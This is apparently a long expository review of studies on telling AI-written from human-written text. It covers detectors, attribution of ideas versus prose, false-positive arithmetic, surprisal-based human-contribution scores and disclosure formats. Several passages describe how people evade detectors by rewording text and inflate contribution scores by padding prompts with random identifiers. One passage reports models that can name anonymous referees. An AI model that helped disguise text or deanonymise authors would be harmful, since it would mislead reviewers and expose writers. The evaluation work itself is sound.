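*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Only two of the 24 estimates for text were clearly better than chance. Hungarian readers correctly identified short narratives as human or AI-written 66% of the time. Women chatting online correctly identified their partner as human or AI 85% of the time if they knew it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they didn't.

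Accuracy in judging whether a person or AI wrote a text averaged 58% for application statements, essays and manuscripts, the kinds of text people use to judge an author's ability. Trainee teachers scored 49.9% on school essays, and experienced surgeons scored 54% on full-length manuscripts from their own field.

However, Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of raters, so a very small study can't show that its raters beat chance, however well they do. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, yet their study is not among the two counted as beating chance. The review is therefore good evidence about average readers but not about the best ones.

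*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot tell human from machine-written news, but it adds little to this review. Its 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments of news fragments and gave human and machine text almost the same average rating. However, about 98% of the fragments came from machines, so perhaps 50 of the judgments concerned human writing. The models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, are also old. The paper reports a median of 12 fragments per person, which would require more than 6,000 judgments, so something in its description of the data is wrong.

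*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the bus memo, in which a model revised posts that people had written. The 214 readers recognised the revision 49% of the time and assumed a human author when in doubt. One of the four prompts told the model to add an idea that was not in the original post. Readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy, but the same prompt also asked for a more engaging style, which may explain the higher ratings.

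Experience with language models seems to help readers a great deal in recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who often used language models for writing to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were AI-generated. Half were by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, and the group's majority vote was wrong on one article. Four people without that experience labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI, and reported an average confidence of 4 out of 5. These inexperienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. The experienced readers knew which words models overused and noticed formulaic structures.

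This skill can fail when the model or the prompt changes. One of the five readers caught at least 87% of the articles by the two older models, 17% of those by o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles disguised with a further prompt. There seems to be no comparable test with current models. A manager who believes he can spot AI writing should test himself on 20 recent texts whose origin a colleague knows.

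### Four combinations of words and ideas

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) defines a text's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation, and its prose as the words that express them. Each can come from a person or a model.

| Ideas | Prose | How the memo might have come about |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The analyst works out the argument and writes it up |
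| Model | Person | She asks a model for arguments and writes them up in her own words |
| Model | Model | She types "write a memo about electric buses" and hands in the result |
| Person | Model | She dictates every point, and a model turns them into paragraphs |

The actual memo doesn't fit any row exactly, because its main ideas were the analyst's and the lease term was the model's. A detector that gives a single result for all the memo's ideas can't separate the lease term from the rest.

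In August 2026, the commercial detector Pangram flagged an op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller in *The Wall Street Journal* as entirely AI-generated. He replied, "Of course I used AI". The editor of the paper's opinion pages defended the article, saying that what matters is whether it "reflects an author's original argument". Pangram judges only the words, so its result could not show whether the argument was Druckenmiller's own.

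Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, built a detector for the editor's question. It works in three steps:

1. A model reduces the text to an outline. Each item gives a passage's function, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content.
2. For training, a model also rewords the outlines, so that little of the original wording remains.
3. A second model learns from about a million of these outlines to predict whether Pangram had labelled the original text human or AI.

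Nobody has a million documents with reliable labels for who had the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues therefore assume that the ideas and words of a typical web page have the same source, and use the label for the words as a rough label for the ideas. IdeaLens is not trained on the words themselves, so it has to rely on differences in the content.

One test of IdeaLens used documents that GPT-5.6 models had written from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the model had received only a topic, and 6.8% when it had received a full outline of a human text. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents written from full outlines, correctly, because a model had written the words. The test favors IdeaLens, though, because the most detailed plans were outlines of the same type as those it reads.

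IdeaLens estimated a 98.3% probability that the ideas in Druckenmiller's article came from AI. Rajendhran and colleagues note that this is a prediction, not direct evidence of how he worked, and the editor offered no chat logs either. A person can sincerely hold an opinion and still have a model come up with the arguments for it, so the editor and the detector could both be right.

### What the best detectors can tell

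Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including essays, peer reviews, news, fiction and web pages. Each model had no web access and received one document with a prompt to judge the ideas and the prose separately and quote its evidence. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for Pangram 4.1, IdeaLens and three leading models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

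| Ideas / prose | Documents | Prose, three models | Prose, Pangram | Ideas, three models | Ideas, IdeaLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human / human | 11,689 | 99–99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8–99.9% | 99.7% |
| AI / human | 50 | 96–100% | 96% | 62–72% | 68% |
| AI / AI | 16,149 | 97–99% | 96.7% | 92–95% | 85% |
| Human / AI | 8,539 | 81–83% | not scored | 97–98% | 95.5% |

A strong general model is now about as good as the best specialised detector at recognising a text that is AI-written throughout. Of the 9,687 English texts most certain to be human-written, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. In a separate study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common.

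These results don't extend to every chatbot. In the same tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged about 2% of the human texts, and the 2024 model GPT-4o got only 55% of its verdicts on prose right, on a smaller sample. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, but the paper mainly finds that cheaper general models can match the company's product.

The three models average 89–90% accuracy in judging who had the ideas. Each average weights the table's rows equally, so a quarter of it depends on just 50 documents. If GPT-6.1 Sol had judged five more of those 50 correctly, its average would have risen from 90.2% to 92.7%.

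Those 50 documents are short stories that 17 computer science students and faculty members wrote from outlines of AI-generated stories, without seeing the originals. When Desai and colleagues ran more models on the same stories, the leading commercial ones ranged from 30% correct for Gemini 4 Argon to 98% for Claude Fable 5.2. That gap is too large to be luck, but 50 stories are too few to rank the models in between. IdeaLens's 68%, for example, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 54% to 79%.

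Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. In most of the stories whose ideas IdeaLens labeled human, the writer had added new events or details of an imagined world to the outline. The ideas in such a story come from both the writer and the model, so neither "human" nor "AI" is quite the right label.

None of these studies tested a report or memo whose author took a model's arguments and wrote them up herself. A manager would most like help with this case because the author's memory is least reliable there, as Zindulka and colleagues found.

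The features that lead a detector to its score can be more useful than the score itself. Rajendhran and colleagues examined what led IdeaLens to score an idea as human or AI. AI ideas tended to include details that would fit any similar subject, numbers without a comparison, claims that went beyond the evidence, and recommendations with no downside. Human ideas more often included a detail that could change the conclusion, such as a camera's battery hatch that won't open on a tripod. Similarly, "nobody in our workshop can service these buses" could only come from someone who knew the workshop. "Leasing offers flexibility" could appear in a memo about any vehicle, so the manager can question it whoever wrote it.

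### Who contributed a particular insight

In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) tried to trace single sentences, which is closer to the question about the eight-year lease. Their data set, InsightTrace, starts from 4,057 scientific papers and 12,660 peer reviews, nearly all written before models were in wide use. Three models then produced more reviews by rewording a human review, expanding a few of a human reviewer's criticisms into a full review, or writing one from the paper alone.

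Even a model that is only rewording a text can add a point of its own. GPT-4o therefore compared each sentence with the human source and labelled its insight as human if the source fully implied it, hybrid if the source partly implied it, and AI if the source did not imply it. When GPT-4o had reworded a complete review, about 91% of the sentences were labelled human and 5.5% were labelled AI.

At first, the better detectors scored around 90% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Zou and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the test sentences to remove cues such as hedges, first-person phrases and, in a second round, evaluative language and the structure of recommendations. Scores fell to about 60%. The detectors had been using signs of who wrote a sentence to predict who had thought of it.

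Their own system, InsightShield, is trained in two stages to unlearn this shortcut. In the first, it learns to predict both who wrote a sentence and who contributed its insight. In the second, it changes its internal description of the sentence until the first-stage predictors do no better than chance, while a new predictor learns to identify the contributor from what is left. InsightShield still fell from 92–94% to 66–68%, but without the second stage it fell to 47–58%.

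The size of the drop is hard to interpret. Removing evaluative language may also remove part of the insight, which would make the test too hard. But Zou and colleagues left the original human reviews unchanged, so style could still reveal that humans wrote them.

What remained after the rewriting was mainly a difference in where the insights came from.

| Source of the insight | Human insights | AI insights |
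|---|---|---|
| Generic point that needs no access to the paper | 18.0% | 44.5% |
| Something the paper states | 21.9% | 38.6% |
| Reasoning from the paper's evidence | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Knowledge from outside the paper | 28.0% | 2.7% |
| Judgment based on experience | 28.9% | 11.1% |

The human reviewers brought in more knowledge from outside the paper than the models did, but they did not reason more about the paper itself. But GPT-4o assigned these categories, and the models that wrote the AI reviews were old or small and had received only the paper and a request. An agent with a search tool can bring in a lot of outside knowledge. In the bus memo, the model supplied 40 outside sources, and the analyst's most distinctive contribution was a fact about the workshop that no search would find.

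InsightShield also reads the sentences before and after the one it is judging, and it appears to use them mostly as a hint about who was contributing at that point. When Zou and colleagues replaced the surrounding sentences with unrelated ones from the same class of contributor, performance hardly changed. When the replacements came from another class, it dropped from about 92% to 32%. In a mixed document, InsightShield would therefore be prone to misjudge a model's sentence about an eight-year lease in the middle of the analyst's own argument.

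### Why the two studies disagree

The 90% accuracy on ideas and the 60% score on insights need not contradict each other, because the tasks differ in almost every respect. Desai and colleagues' models judged whole documents, averaging 751 words, and could use style as well as content. They could answer "both", but the scoring used their estimate of AI's share, counting at least half as AI and anything less as human. Zou and colleagues' detectors judged one sentence at a time, without most of the stylistic cues, and had to tell three classes apart, including the awkward "hybrid". Zou and colleagues' labels came from GPT-4o, while most of Desai and colleagues' labels followed from how the text was produced. The detectors were also much weaker models. GPT-4o mini, which Zou and colleagues prompted directly, scored below 50% even before they removed any cues from GPT-4o's sentences.

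Length alone could account for much of the difference. Suppose a judge labels single sentences "human" or "AI" and is right about 60% of the time. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 sentences would be right 85% of the time. Errors within one document are correlated, so the gain would be smaller, but the judge would still do better with many sentences than with one.

Desai and colleagues' test may also be easier than it looks. Their documents with human ideas and AI prose include human texts that a model had barely changed, so a detector could classify the ideas as human because most of the words still are. IdeaLens is better evidence that the ideas themselves can help show whether they came from a human or a model, since it is given only an outline and still recognised 85% of the fully AI texts.

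A manager can take a detector's verdict on a whole document fairly seriously if either the human or the model supplied nearly all the ideas, but shouldn't use a detector to determine who thought of a particular claim. Measuring how much each contributed requires the prompt as well as the text.

### How many flags are false

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags. People easily mistake it for the share of flags that are wrong, which also depends on how many of the texts are AI-written. If a detector catches a share *d* of AI texts and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, and a share *p* of all texts are AI-written, then

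false flags ÷ all flags = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

The same detector produces a larger share of false flags when fewer of the texts it checks are AI-written. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.5% might check 10,000 texts. If a fifth of them are AI-written, it correctly flags 1,940 of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 40 of the 8,000 human ones, so 2% of its flags are false. If only 1% are AI-written, it correctly flags 97 and wrongly flags about 50, so about a third of its flags are false.

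| False positive rate | False flags if 20% of texts are AI-written | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 34% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% |

Desai and colleagues measured how often models mistook human writing for AI-generated text. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 0.01% on the benchmark texts, many of them years old, and 0.5% on 812 news articles published after the models' release. Some other models reached up to 5% on the news articles. The 0.5% is about four articles, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.3%. It could also be zero, because Pangram's verdict was the only evidence that people wrote the articles.

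By the same calculation, an untrained reader's suspicion is almost no evidence that a text is AI-written. If a fifth of the texts were AI-written, 79% of accusations would be false at the rates Russell and colleagues measured for inexperienced readers, compared with 80% for accusations made at random.

For a single author, *p* is how likely the reviewer thought AI use was before he ran the detector. The manager knows that everyone in the office uses a model, so he would learn nothing from a flag on the bus memo. A teacher who has good reason to trust a pupil should give a flag less weight than a teacher who doesn't. If she checks 900 honest essays a year with a false positive rate of 0.5%, she should expect four or five false flags.

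A second detector can remove many of the errors of a weak one. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Pangram 4 found no AI or AI-assisted writing in any of the 1,593 pages from the control period that an open detector had flagged. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Rajendhran and colleagues warn against using their detectors' predictions alone as conclusive evidence of AI use, which matters because some venues act on detector results.

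### When people disagree about what counts as AI-written

Pangram has no score in the table for human ideas in AI prose because it defines AI-edited text differently from Desai and colleagues. They count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a threshold. The two detectors can therefore disagree about whether a student used AI on a lightly edited essay, even when both work as designed.

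The disagreement affects many people because correcting language is a common use of models. Rajendhran and colleagues report that after a model had made minor corrections to student essays, Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of them and IdeaLens flagged 0.5%. Whether Pangram 4's flags are false positives depends on whether the rule is about words or ideas, so an organisation has to decide that before it chooses a detector.

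Counting changed words doesn't settle the matter either, since deleting a single "perhaps" can turn a doubt into a claim.

People also misread detector scores. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) objects to treating a detector's percentage as an independently established share of AI text. It notes that the documentation for Pangram 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from what the detector is meant to judge, and warns of errors when software extracts text from a PDF. A manager who uploads the memo as a PDF with its 40 references would ignore two of these limits.

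### Unequal errors and disguise

A detector with a low average false positive rate can still have a high rate for one group. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that detectors of the time were biased against non-native English writers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that the May 2026 version of Pangram has a lower false positive rate on such writing. Desai and colleagues' corpus includes 657 essays by English learners, and Pangram flagged none of the English human texts they counted. This is encouraging, but even zero flags in 657 essays would be compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 0.5%.

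Even if detectors make no mistakes, a rule about who wrote the words still treats people with the same ideas differently. Someone who thinks through an argument in Polish and has a model translate it into English has to explain herself, while a native English speaker who can write the same argument unaided does not. Detectors also miss more AI text in languages other than English. Pangram 4 detected 71% of the non-English AI texts in one benchmark.

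People can disguise a model's text to avoid detection, for instance by having software rewrite it to sound more human. Current detectors resist this better than older ones. In Rajendhran and colleagues' tests, such attempts lowered the detection rate by an average of 4.9 percentage points for Pangram 4 and 6.4 for IdeaLens. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in July 2026 that detectors sometimes miss AI text that imitates a real author. A detector of prose will also usually miss a model's ideas if a person writes them up herself. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of the 50 stories that people had written that way.

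A reviewer therefore learns more from a detector's flag than from the lack of one, and detectors will tend to catch people who weren't trying to hide anything.

### Models that can name the author

Desai and colleagues made small changes to the same prompt to ask Claude Fable 5.2 which person had written a text. It named the right reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The model can't have memorised the answers, because neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public. It also correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum.

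Accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing was probably in the model's training data. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of only 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, so it would be unlikely to recognise an analyst who has published nothing. But its confident answers could expose writers it does recognise. On recently published texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of 25% or more.

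This creates a risk when an editor asks a model whether a referee's report is AI-written, because the same model may also be able to identify the referee if the editor adds one more sentence to the request. Even the models that refused most often, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, did so for fewer than 2% of the documents. The model is therefore unlikely to stop an editor, and the journal would have to control what its editors may ask.

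Referees can partly protect their anonymity by having a model reword their reports. In a smaller set of 398 private reviews, this lowered the share that two models could attribute to their authors from about 41% to 15%. But rewording turns the referee's own words into AI prose, which a detector may flag.

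## Scoring the human share from the prompt and the output

Suppose the manager finds the analyst's 150-word note after all. He now has both the prompt and the memo, and wants to know how much of the memo came from her. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (Xie, Qi et al., 2024) calculates this from how much the note helps a language model predict the memo. If it helps a lot, the analyst supplied much of the memo's information. If the note doesn't help, the information came from somewhere else, presumably from the model she used.

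### How the score works

A language model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

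Let *x* be the prompt and *y* the finished text. I(*y*) is the surprisal of the text when the scoring model has no prompt, and I(*y*|*x*) is its surprisal when the model has the prompt. The score is

φ = 1 − I(*y*|*x*) / I(*y*)

If a text has 100 nats of surprisal under the model without the prompt and 40 with it, then φ = 1 − 40/100 = 0.6. The prompt accounts for 60% of the text's surprisal.

The memo's sentence about the workshop shows why this is sensible. A model that knows nothing about the authority could hardly predict that nobody there can service electric buses. The analyst's note makes that sentence easy to predict, so the sentence raises her score. The eight-year lease is about as hard to predict with the note as without it, so it adds almost nothing to her score.

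Xie and colleagues also estimate the human contribution to texts without a prompt. They assume that any plausible prompt would lower the surprisal to a fixed level *b* per token, which gives a minimum human contribution of 1 − *b* ÷ (average surprisal per token). For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, *b* is 0.55, so a text that averages 0.85 nats per token scores about 0.35. A more unusual text scores higher.

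### The evidence for it

Xie and colleagues had models produce texts with decreasing levels of human input. The models polished a complete human draft, expanded a summary, wrote from a title, and finally wrote from just a subject. The score fell as human input decreased. In 95.93% of 1,500 pairs, the case with the higher score was also the one people judged to have more human contribution. These pairs excluded the closest cases, since their scores had to differ by more than 0.1. Prompts that asked the model to use rare words or imitate a human style did not distort the score.

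Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, repeated the ladder with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 of Xie and colleagues' news items and got the same order on average. But even the articles written from a subject alone scored 0.49, so someone who types a few words and accepts the output gets credit for nearly half the article.

The likely reason is that the score compares the prompt with no context at all. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) object to this in *Value Over Language Model* because even the least informative real request tells the model what the task is. Without a prompt, a model has no basis for predicting whether the next text will be a recipe or a memo about buses, so merely naming the subject makes the text much less surprising. A score of 0.6 for the bus memo would therefore not mean that the analyst had supplied 60% of what matters in it.

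Amin and colleagues raise a more basic problem. On the ladder, prompts with more information also reflect more human contribution, so the ladder can't show which of the two the score measures. To find out, the researchers had to add information to a prompt without adding human contribution.

### Eight meaningless codes

In their one-step method, specificity padding, they asked a model to write a news article from a title and include a few random identifiers word for word, such as "Virelia-C22D8", "PX-7A9-A11" and "244.6 ms". The identifiers had nothing to do with the news.

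| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A complete human draft to polish | 0.85 |
| A title and eight random identifiers | 0.75 |
| A summary of the article's key ideas | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| A subject | 0.49 |

The figure for the padded prompt comes from all 300 news items, where the title alone averaged 0.55. The other rows come from the 30-item subset. On that subset, too, the identifiers added 20 points on a 100-point scale, more than the 17 points added by going from a title to the key ideas.

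Padding raised the average score by 13 to 27 points across seven models with 3.8 to 753 billion parameters. The score rose for 2,040 of 2,100 articles.

The padded and unpadded articles are different texts, however, so some other difference between them could have affected the scores. Amin and colleagues therefore devised the context-swap test, which scores one unchanged text several times and varies only the prompt that the scoring model receives. The prompt contains either the identifiers that appear in the text, different identifiers of the same kind, or none. They ran the test on articles to which they had added a line of identifiers at the end, and on articles into which the model had worked the identifiers itself. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B:

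| Identifiers in the prompt | Line added at the end | Worked into the article |
|---|---|---|
| The same ones as in the text | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Different ones of the same kind | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.17 | 0.23 |

With the added line, scores were higher with the same identifiers than with none for every article and every model, by 32 to 51 points on average. Different identifiers produced part of this gain, because the scoring model could still use them to predict the form of the codes. The remaining 16 to 29 points came from exact copying.

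The gap was even larger for articles in which the model had used the identifiers. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, these articles averaged 85% human when the scoring model received the full prompt and 15% when it received the request without the identifiers. Such a disagreement could easily arise in practice, because a company that runs a chatbot keeps the whole prompt, including any instructions or documents its software adds, while a teacher may see only what the student typed. They could reach opposite conclusions about the same essay even if both calculated correctly.

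Amin and colleagues found much the same in 200 scientific abstracts. In all these tests, each model scored only its own texts, which may make the scores especially sensitive to exact strings.

### Why rare strings earn so much credit

The explanation is a short piece of algebra. Divide a text into passages. The surprisal of the whole text is the sum of the passages' surprisals, each calculated from the text before it. It follows that

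φ = *w*<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>φ<sub>2</sub> + …

where φ<sub>1</sub> is the score of the first passage taken by itself and *w*<sub>1</sub> is its share of the text's total surprisal without the prompt. The score is thus an average over the passages, weighted by how surprising each one is. How long or important a passage is makes no difference.

Amin and colleagues give the example of an article with 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40, followed by a line of identifiers with 100 nats. The prompt contains the identifiers, so the line's own score is 0.95. The article has four fifths of the surprisal and the line has one fifth, so the whole text scores

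0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The line has added 11 points without changing a word of the article. If the scoring model doesn't get the identifiers and the line's own score drops to zero, the same text scores 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32.

Real identifiers can account for far more than a fifth of a text's surprisal, because a random code has several nats per token while fluent text by a model has about one. Amin and colleagues estimate that eight identifiers carried about half the surprisal of a 200-word article.

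Decisions, by contrast, can add almost nothing to the score. Suppose the scoring model assigns equal probability to leasing and buying before it reaches the memo's recommendation. The choice to lease then has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, and later mentions add very little because the memo has already stated it. A random code of five letters and digits has about 18 nats if all 36 characters are equally likely, so copying one code counts about 26 times as much as a decision like the board's.

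The formula also predicts that people who contributed least gain most from cheating by padding, because an added passage pulls the total towards its own score, which raises a low total more than a high one. When Amin and colleagues added the same kind of line to articles from each step of the ladder, scores rose by 14 points for articles written from a title or subject, five for those written from a summary, and almost zero for polished human drafts.

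A manager would notice "Virelia-C22D8" in a memo about buses, and a less conspicuous version of the trick hardly works. In a small trial, requiring the model to use two particular words raised the score by only about three points. But prompts written with no intent to cheat are also full of text that is hard to guess and easy to copy. If the analyst pasted in a manufacturer's brochure and the memo repeated its model numbers and technical data, she would get credit for the manufacturer's work.

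Leaving all numbers and codes out of the calculation would not solve this, because names and quotations have the same effect. It would also remove details that might have come only from the analyst, such as the length of the authority's longest route, so somebody has to judge which details matter.

The estimate that uses no prompt has the opposite weakness, because it treats anything unusual as a sign of human contribution, whether or not a person supplied it. Adding eight identifiers to articles by Llama-3.1-8B raised the estimated minimum from 0.36 to 0.68, with an increase for all 300 articles.

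### A different starting point

Sharma and colleagues propose a score that avoids two of these problems. Instead of comparing the prompt with nothing, they compare the document with one that a model writes from the task description alone. They also keep the document's wording out of the comparison:

1. A model reduces both documents to lists of facts.
2. It writes new documents from each list, and the method measures how surprising these are to a model that knows only the task.
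3. The method removes facts step by step until the rewritten versions of the original are no longer measurably more surprising than the others.

The score is the share of facts that had to be removed. The median was 0.7 for 100 human-written news articles and zero for articles a model wrote from the headlines. Translating the human articles into German or Korean and back hardly changed the results.

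In the bus memo, this method could count a false figure for winter range as a contribution, because a model that knows only the task can't predict a made-up fact. It could also count facts that the analyst's agent found in its 40 sources, unless the comparison model can search the web too. And it could miss a person's own idea if a model would also have had it. Sharma and colleagues say that nobody should use the score as proof of authorship or to penalise anyone.

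### What no transcript can settle

Even a perfect way to weigh the memo's contents would leave another problem, which Amin and colleagues prove affects every method that uses only the recorded prompt and the output.

The same note and memo could have come about in two ways. In one, the analyst spent a week thinking about leases and then typed the 150-word note herself. In the other, she asked a second chatbot for reasons to lease electric buses and pasted its answer into the first chatbot as her note. Suppose we agree that her true contribution was 0.6 in the first case and zero in the second.

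Any method has to give both versions the same score, because the evidence is the same. The true values are 0.6 for the first version and zero for the second, so the safest score is 0.3. It is wrong by 0.3 in both cases, and any other score would be wrong by more than that in one of them.

The same argument works for any pair of values. The distances from an answer to the two ends of a range add up to at least the length of the range, so the larger distance is at least half that length. If the prompt could have been machine-written, the worst-case error is therefore at least half the contribution that depends on who wrote it. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least the length of the range.

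A better model can't solve this problem either. It may learn which version is more common, but the transcript contains no evidence of which one happened. The stronger the apparent evidence that the analyst contributed, the larger the possible error.

Machine-written prompts are common enough for this to matter. Anthropic's *prompting tools* include a generator that drafts prompts for people who don't know how to start. *Clio* (2024), a study of how people use chatbots, found that in a large percentage of conversations in one public collection, users asked for a prompt for the image generator Midjourney. Most of these users probably didn't intend to deceive anyone.

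The same limit applies to methods that don't use predictability. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) used models to break the goals of 638 chatbot conversations into small requirements and trace who had introduced or influenced each one. The chatbots made only 11–26% of the contributions to these goals, but their share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. The eight-year lease is this kind of detail, so the method would suit the memo better than a single score for the whole text. But if the analyst had pasted in a requirement from another chatbot, the method would credit it to her.

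*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument about whether a message in a transcript came from a software tool or from the user. If the user can write the same message, its text can't show which of them it came from. A tag made with a secret key that the user doesn't have can show this, provided someone checks the tag outside the transcript. For the analyst's note, the equivalent would be a record of how she wrote it.

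### What the proof leaves open

The proof concerns the worst case, so a method can still be accurate on average. Suppose the authority somehow knows that nine out of ten such notes are the analysts' own, with a true contribution of 0.6, and that the tenth comes from a chatbot, with a true contribution of 0. A method that always gives a score of 0.6 has an average error of 0.06. But it overstates the contribution of one analyst in ten by 0.6, and the scores don't show which one.

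That may be good enough for a statistic about the whole office. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites one such estimate, that models had probably modified 6.5–16.9% of the text in peer reviews at AI conferences just after ChatGPT's release. Such an estimate can be useful without identifying any reviewer who used a model. The proof doesn't rule out yes-or-no detection either.

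The argument also doesn't apply where the second version of events is impossible. If the analyst wrote her note by hand in a room without a computer or phone, nobody needs to consider whether a chatbot wrote it. Such evidence narrows the range of possible contributions, but the range widens if the author has removed messages from the transcript.

### What the score can report

The human share of a text can vary widely depending on what is measured. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor, saved 26 versions of an essay he wrote with Claude. *Who wrote this?* reports that about 72% of the words in the final text came from Claude, but people caused 87% of the 83 substantive changes. Pangram, an AI detector, scored the essay as 18% AI. These figures don't contradict one another because they measure different things. However, this is only one essay, and Zach and Claude did the counting themselves.

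*NIRVANA* (2026), a data set of student essays written with ChatGPT, measures the student's contribution in two ways. One is the student's share of the words in the final essay. The other is the student's share of all additions and deletions, so a student who cuts a paragraph ChatGPT wrote gets credit for it. Neither measures the effort of planning an essay.

The score that Xie and colleagues proposed measures how much a particular prompt helps a particular model to predict a particular text. They themselves caution that this is not the same as creativity or authorship. Amin and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports such a score name the text, the prompt and the scoring model, and say what the number measures. They also recommend running the context-swap test before relying on a score, and showing which passages earned the credit. An acceptable statement about the memo might read:

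The memo's surprisal under Llama-3.1-8B was 60% lower with the analyst's 150-word note as the prompt than with no prompt. A third of the difference came from bus model numbers.

This statement would still be true if a chatbot had written the note. It also would not determine who owns the memo. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025), that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to give users authorship of a model's output.

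The manager can compare the memo with a 150-word note without a score. Scoring each passage might help more with a transcript of several hundred messages. The scores could point him to passages that are hard to predict from the analyst's messages, such as the one about the eight-year lease, and he could ask her about those first. But many of those passages would be harmless background, and none of these studies tested whether reviewers find unwanted claims faster this way.

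## Disclosure statements and rules for accepting AI-assisted work

If the analyst pointed out the things she never asked the model for when she handed in the memo, the manager wouldn't have to search for them. A disclosure is an author's own statement of how she used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 70% of 5,114 journals had adopted an AI policy, and that these policies mainly require disclosure. Journals, conferences and forums disagree about what a disclosure should contain, and some have decided not to require one.

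### What different statements tell a reviewer

The simplest disclosure statement is a yes-or-no label, such as "AI was used in preparing this memo". This doesn't show how much the model contributed, because it would also be true if the writer had only asked a model to correct the commas.

IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit turns an author's answers to three questions into a standard statement. IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work* lists the questions: how much work the human did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. The third answer identifies someone the manager can ask. The first question is hard to answer for the memo, because the model wrote nearly all the words and the analyst supplied the recommendation.

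People who build AI products have the same difficulty. *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases* (He and Do) reports interviews with 12 of them. One said it would be hard to express the split as a number if they had worked out all the connections in a document and AI had put them into words: "100% of the text is AI, but the thoughts are mine".

The AI Declaration Format is a small file that an author stores next to a document, data set or program. Netherlands eScience Center's *Provenance in the age of AI* presents the format and includes a declaration for the blog post. The declaration names Gemini 3.1, lists drafting and editing among its tasks, and describes the result as "mostly human". A reader still can't tell whether the author or Gemini wrote the first version of any paragraph. The accompanying software reports contradictions, such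 as a file that marks AI as unused but lists three models, but it can't detect a false declaration that is internally consistent. The format's main advantage is that a program can read thousands of these files, for example to find every document made with a model that has a known fault.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) separates how a text was produced from how someone checked it. The basic version has three scales. Form runs from F0 (no changes to an existing text) to F4 (restructuring the whole text). Generation runs from G0 (a person wrote everything) to G5 (a designed process with several prompts or tools). Evaluation, which covers the checking, runs from E0 to E4 and is the scale a reviewer needs most.

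| Level | Meaning | What it could mean for the memo |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No review | The analyst never scrolled past the first page |
| E1 | Automated review only | A second model looked for mistakes |
| E2 | A person reviewed selected parts or aspects | She compared 12 of the 60 claims with their sources |
| E3 | A person reviewed the whole text | She read all 12 pages but opened none of the sources |
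| E4 | Several stages of review, or independent validation | The finance office also checked the cost comparison |

The separation is useful because carefully checked model text can be more reliable than unchecked human text. But the levels record how much of the text somebody reviewed, not what the reviewer compared it with. In the table, the manager would be better off with the analyst's E2 than her E3.

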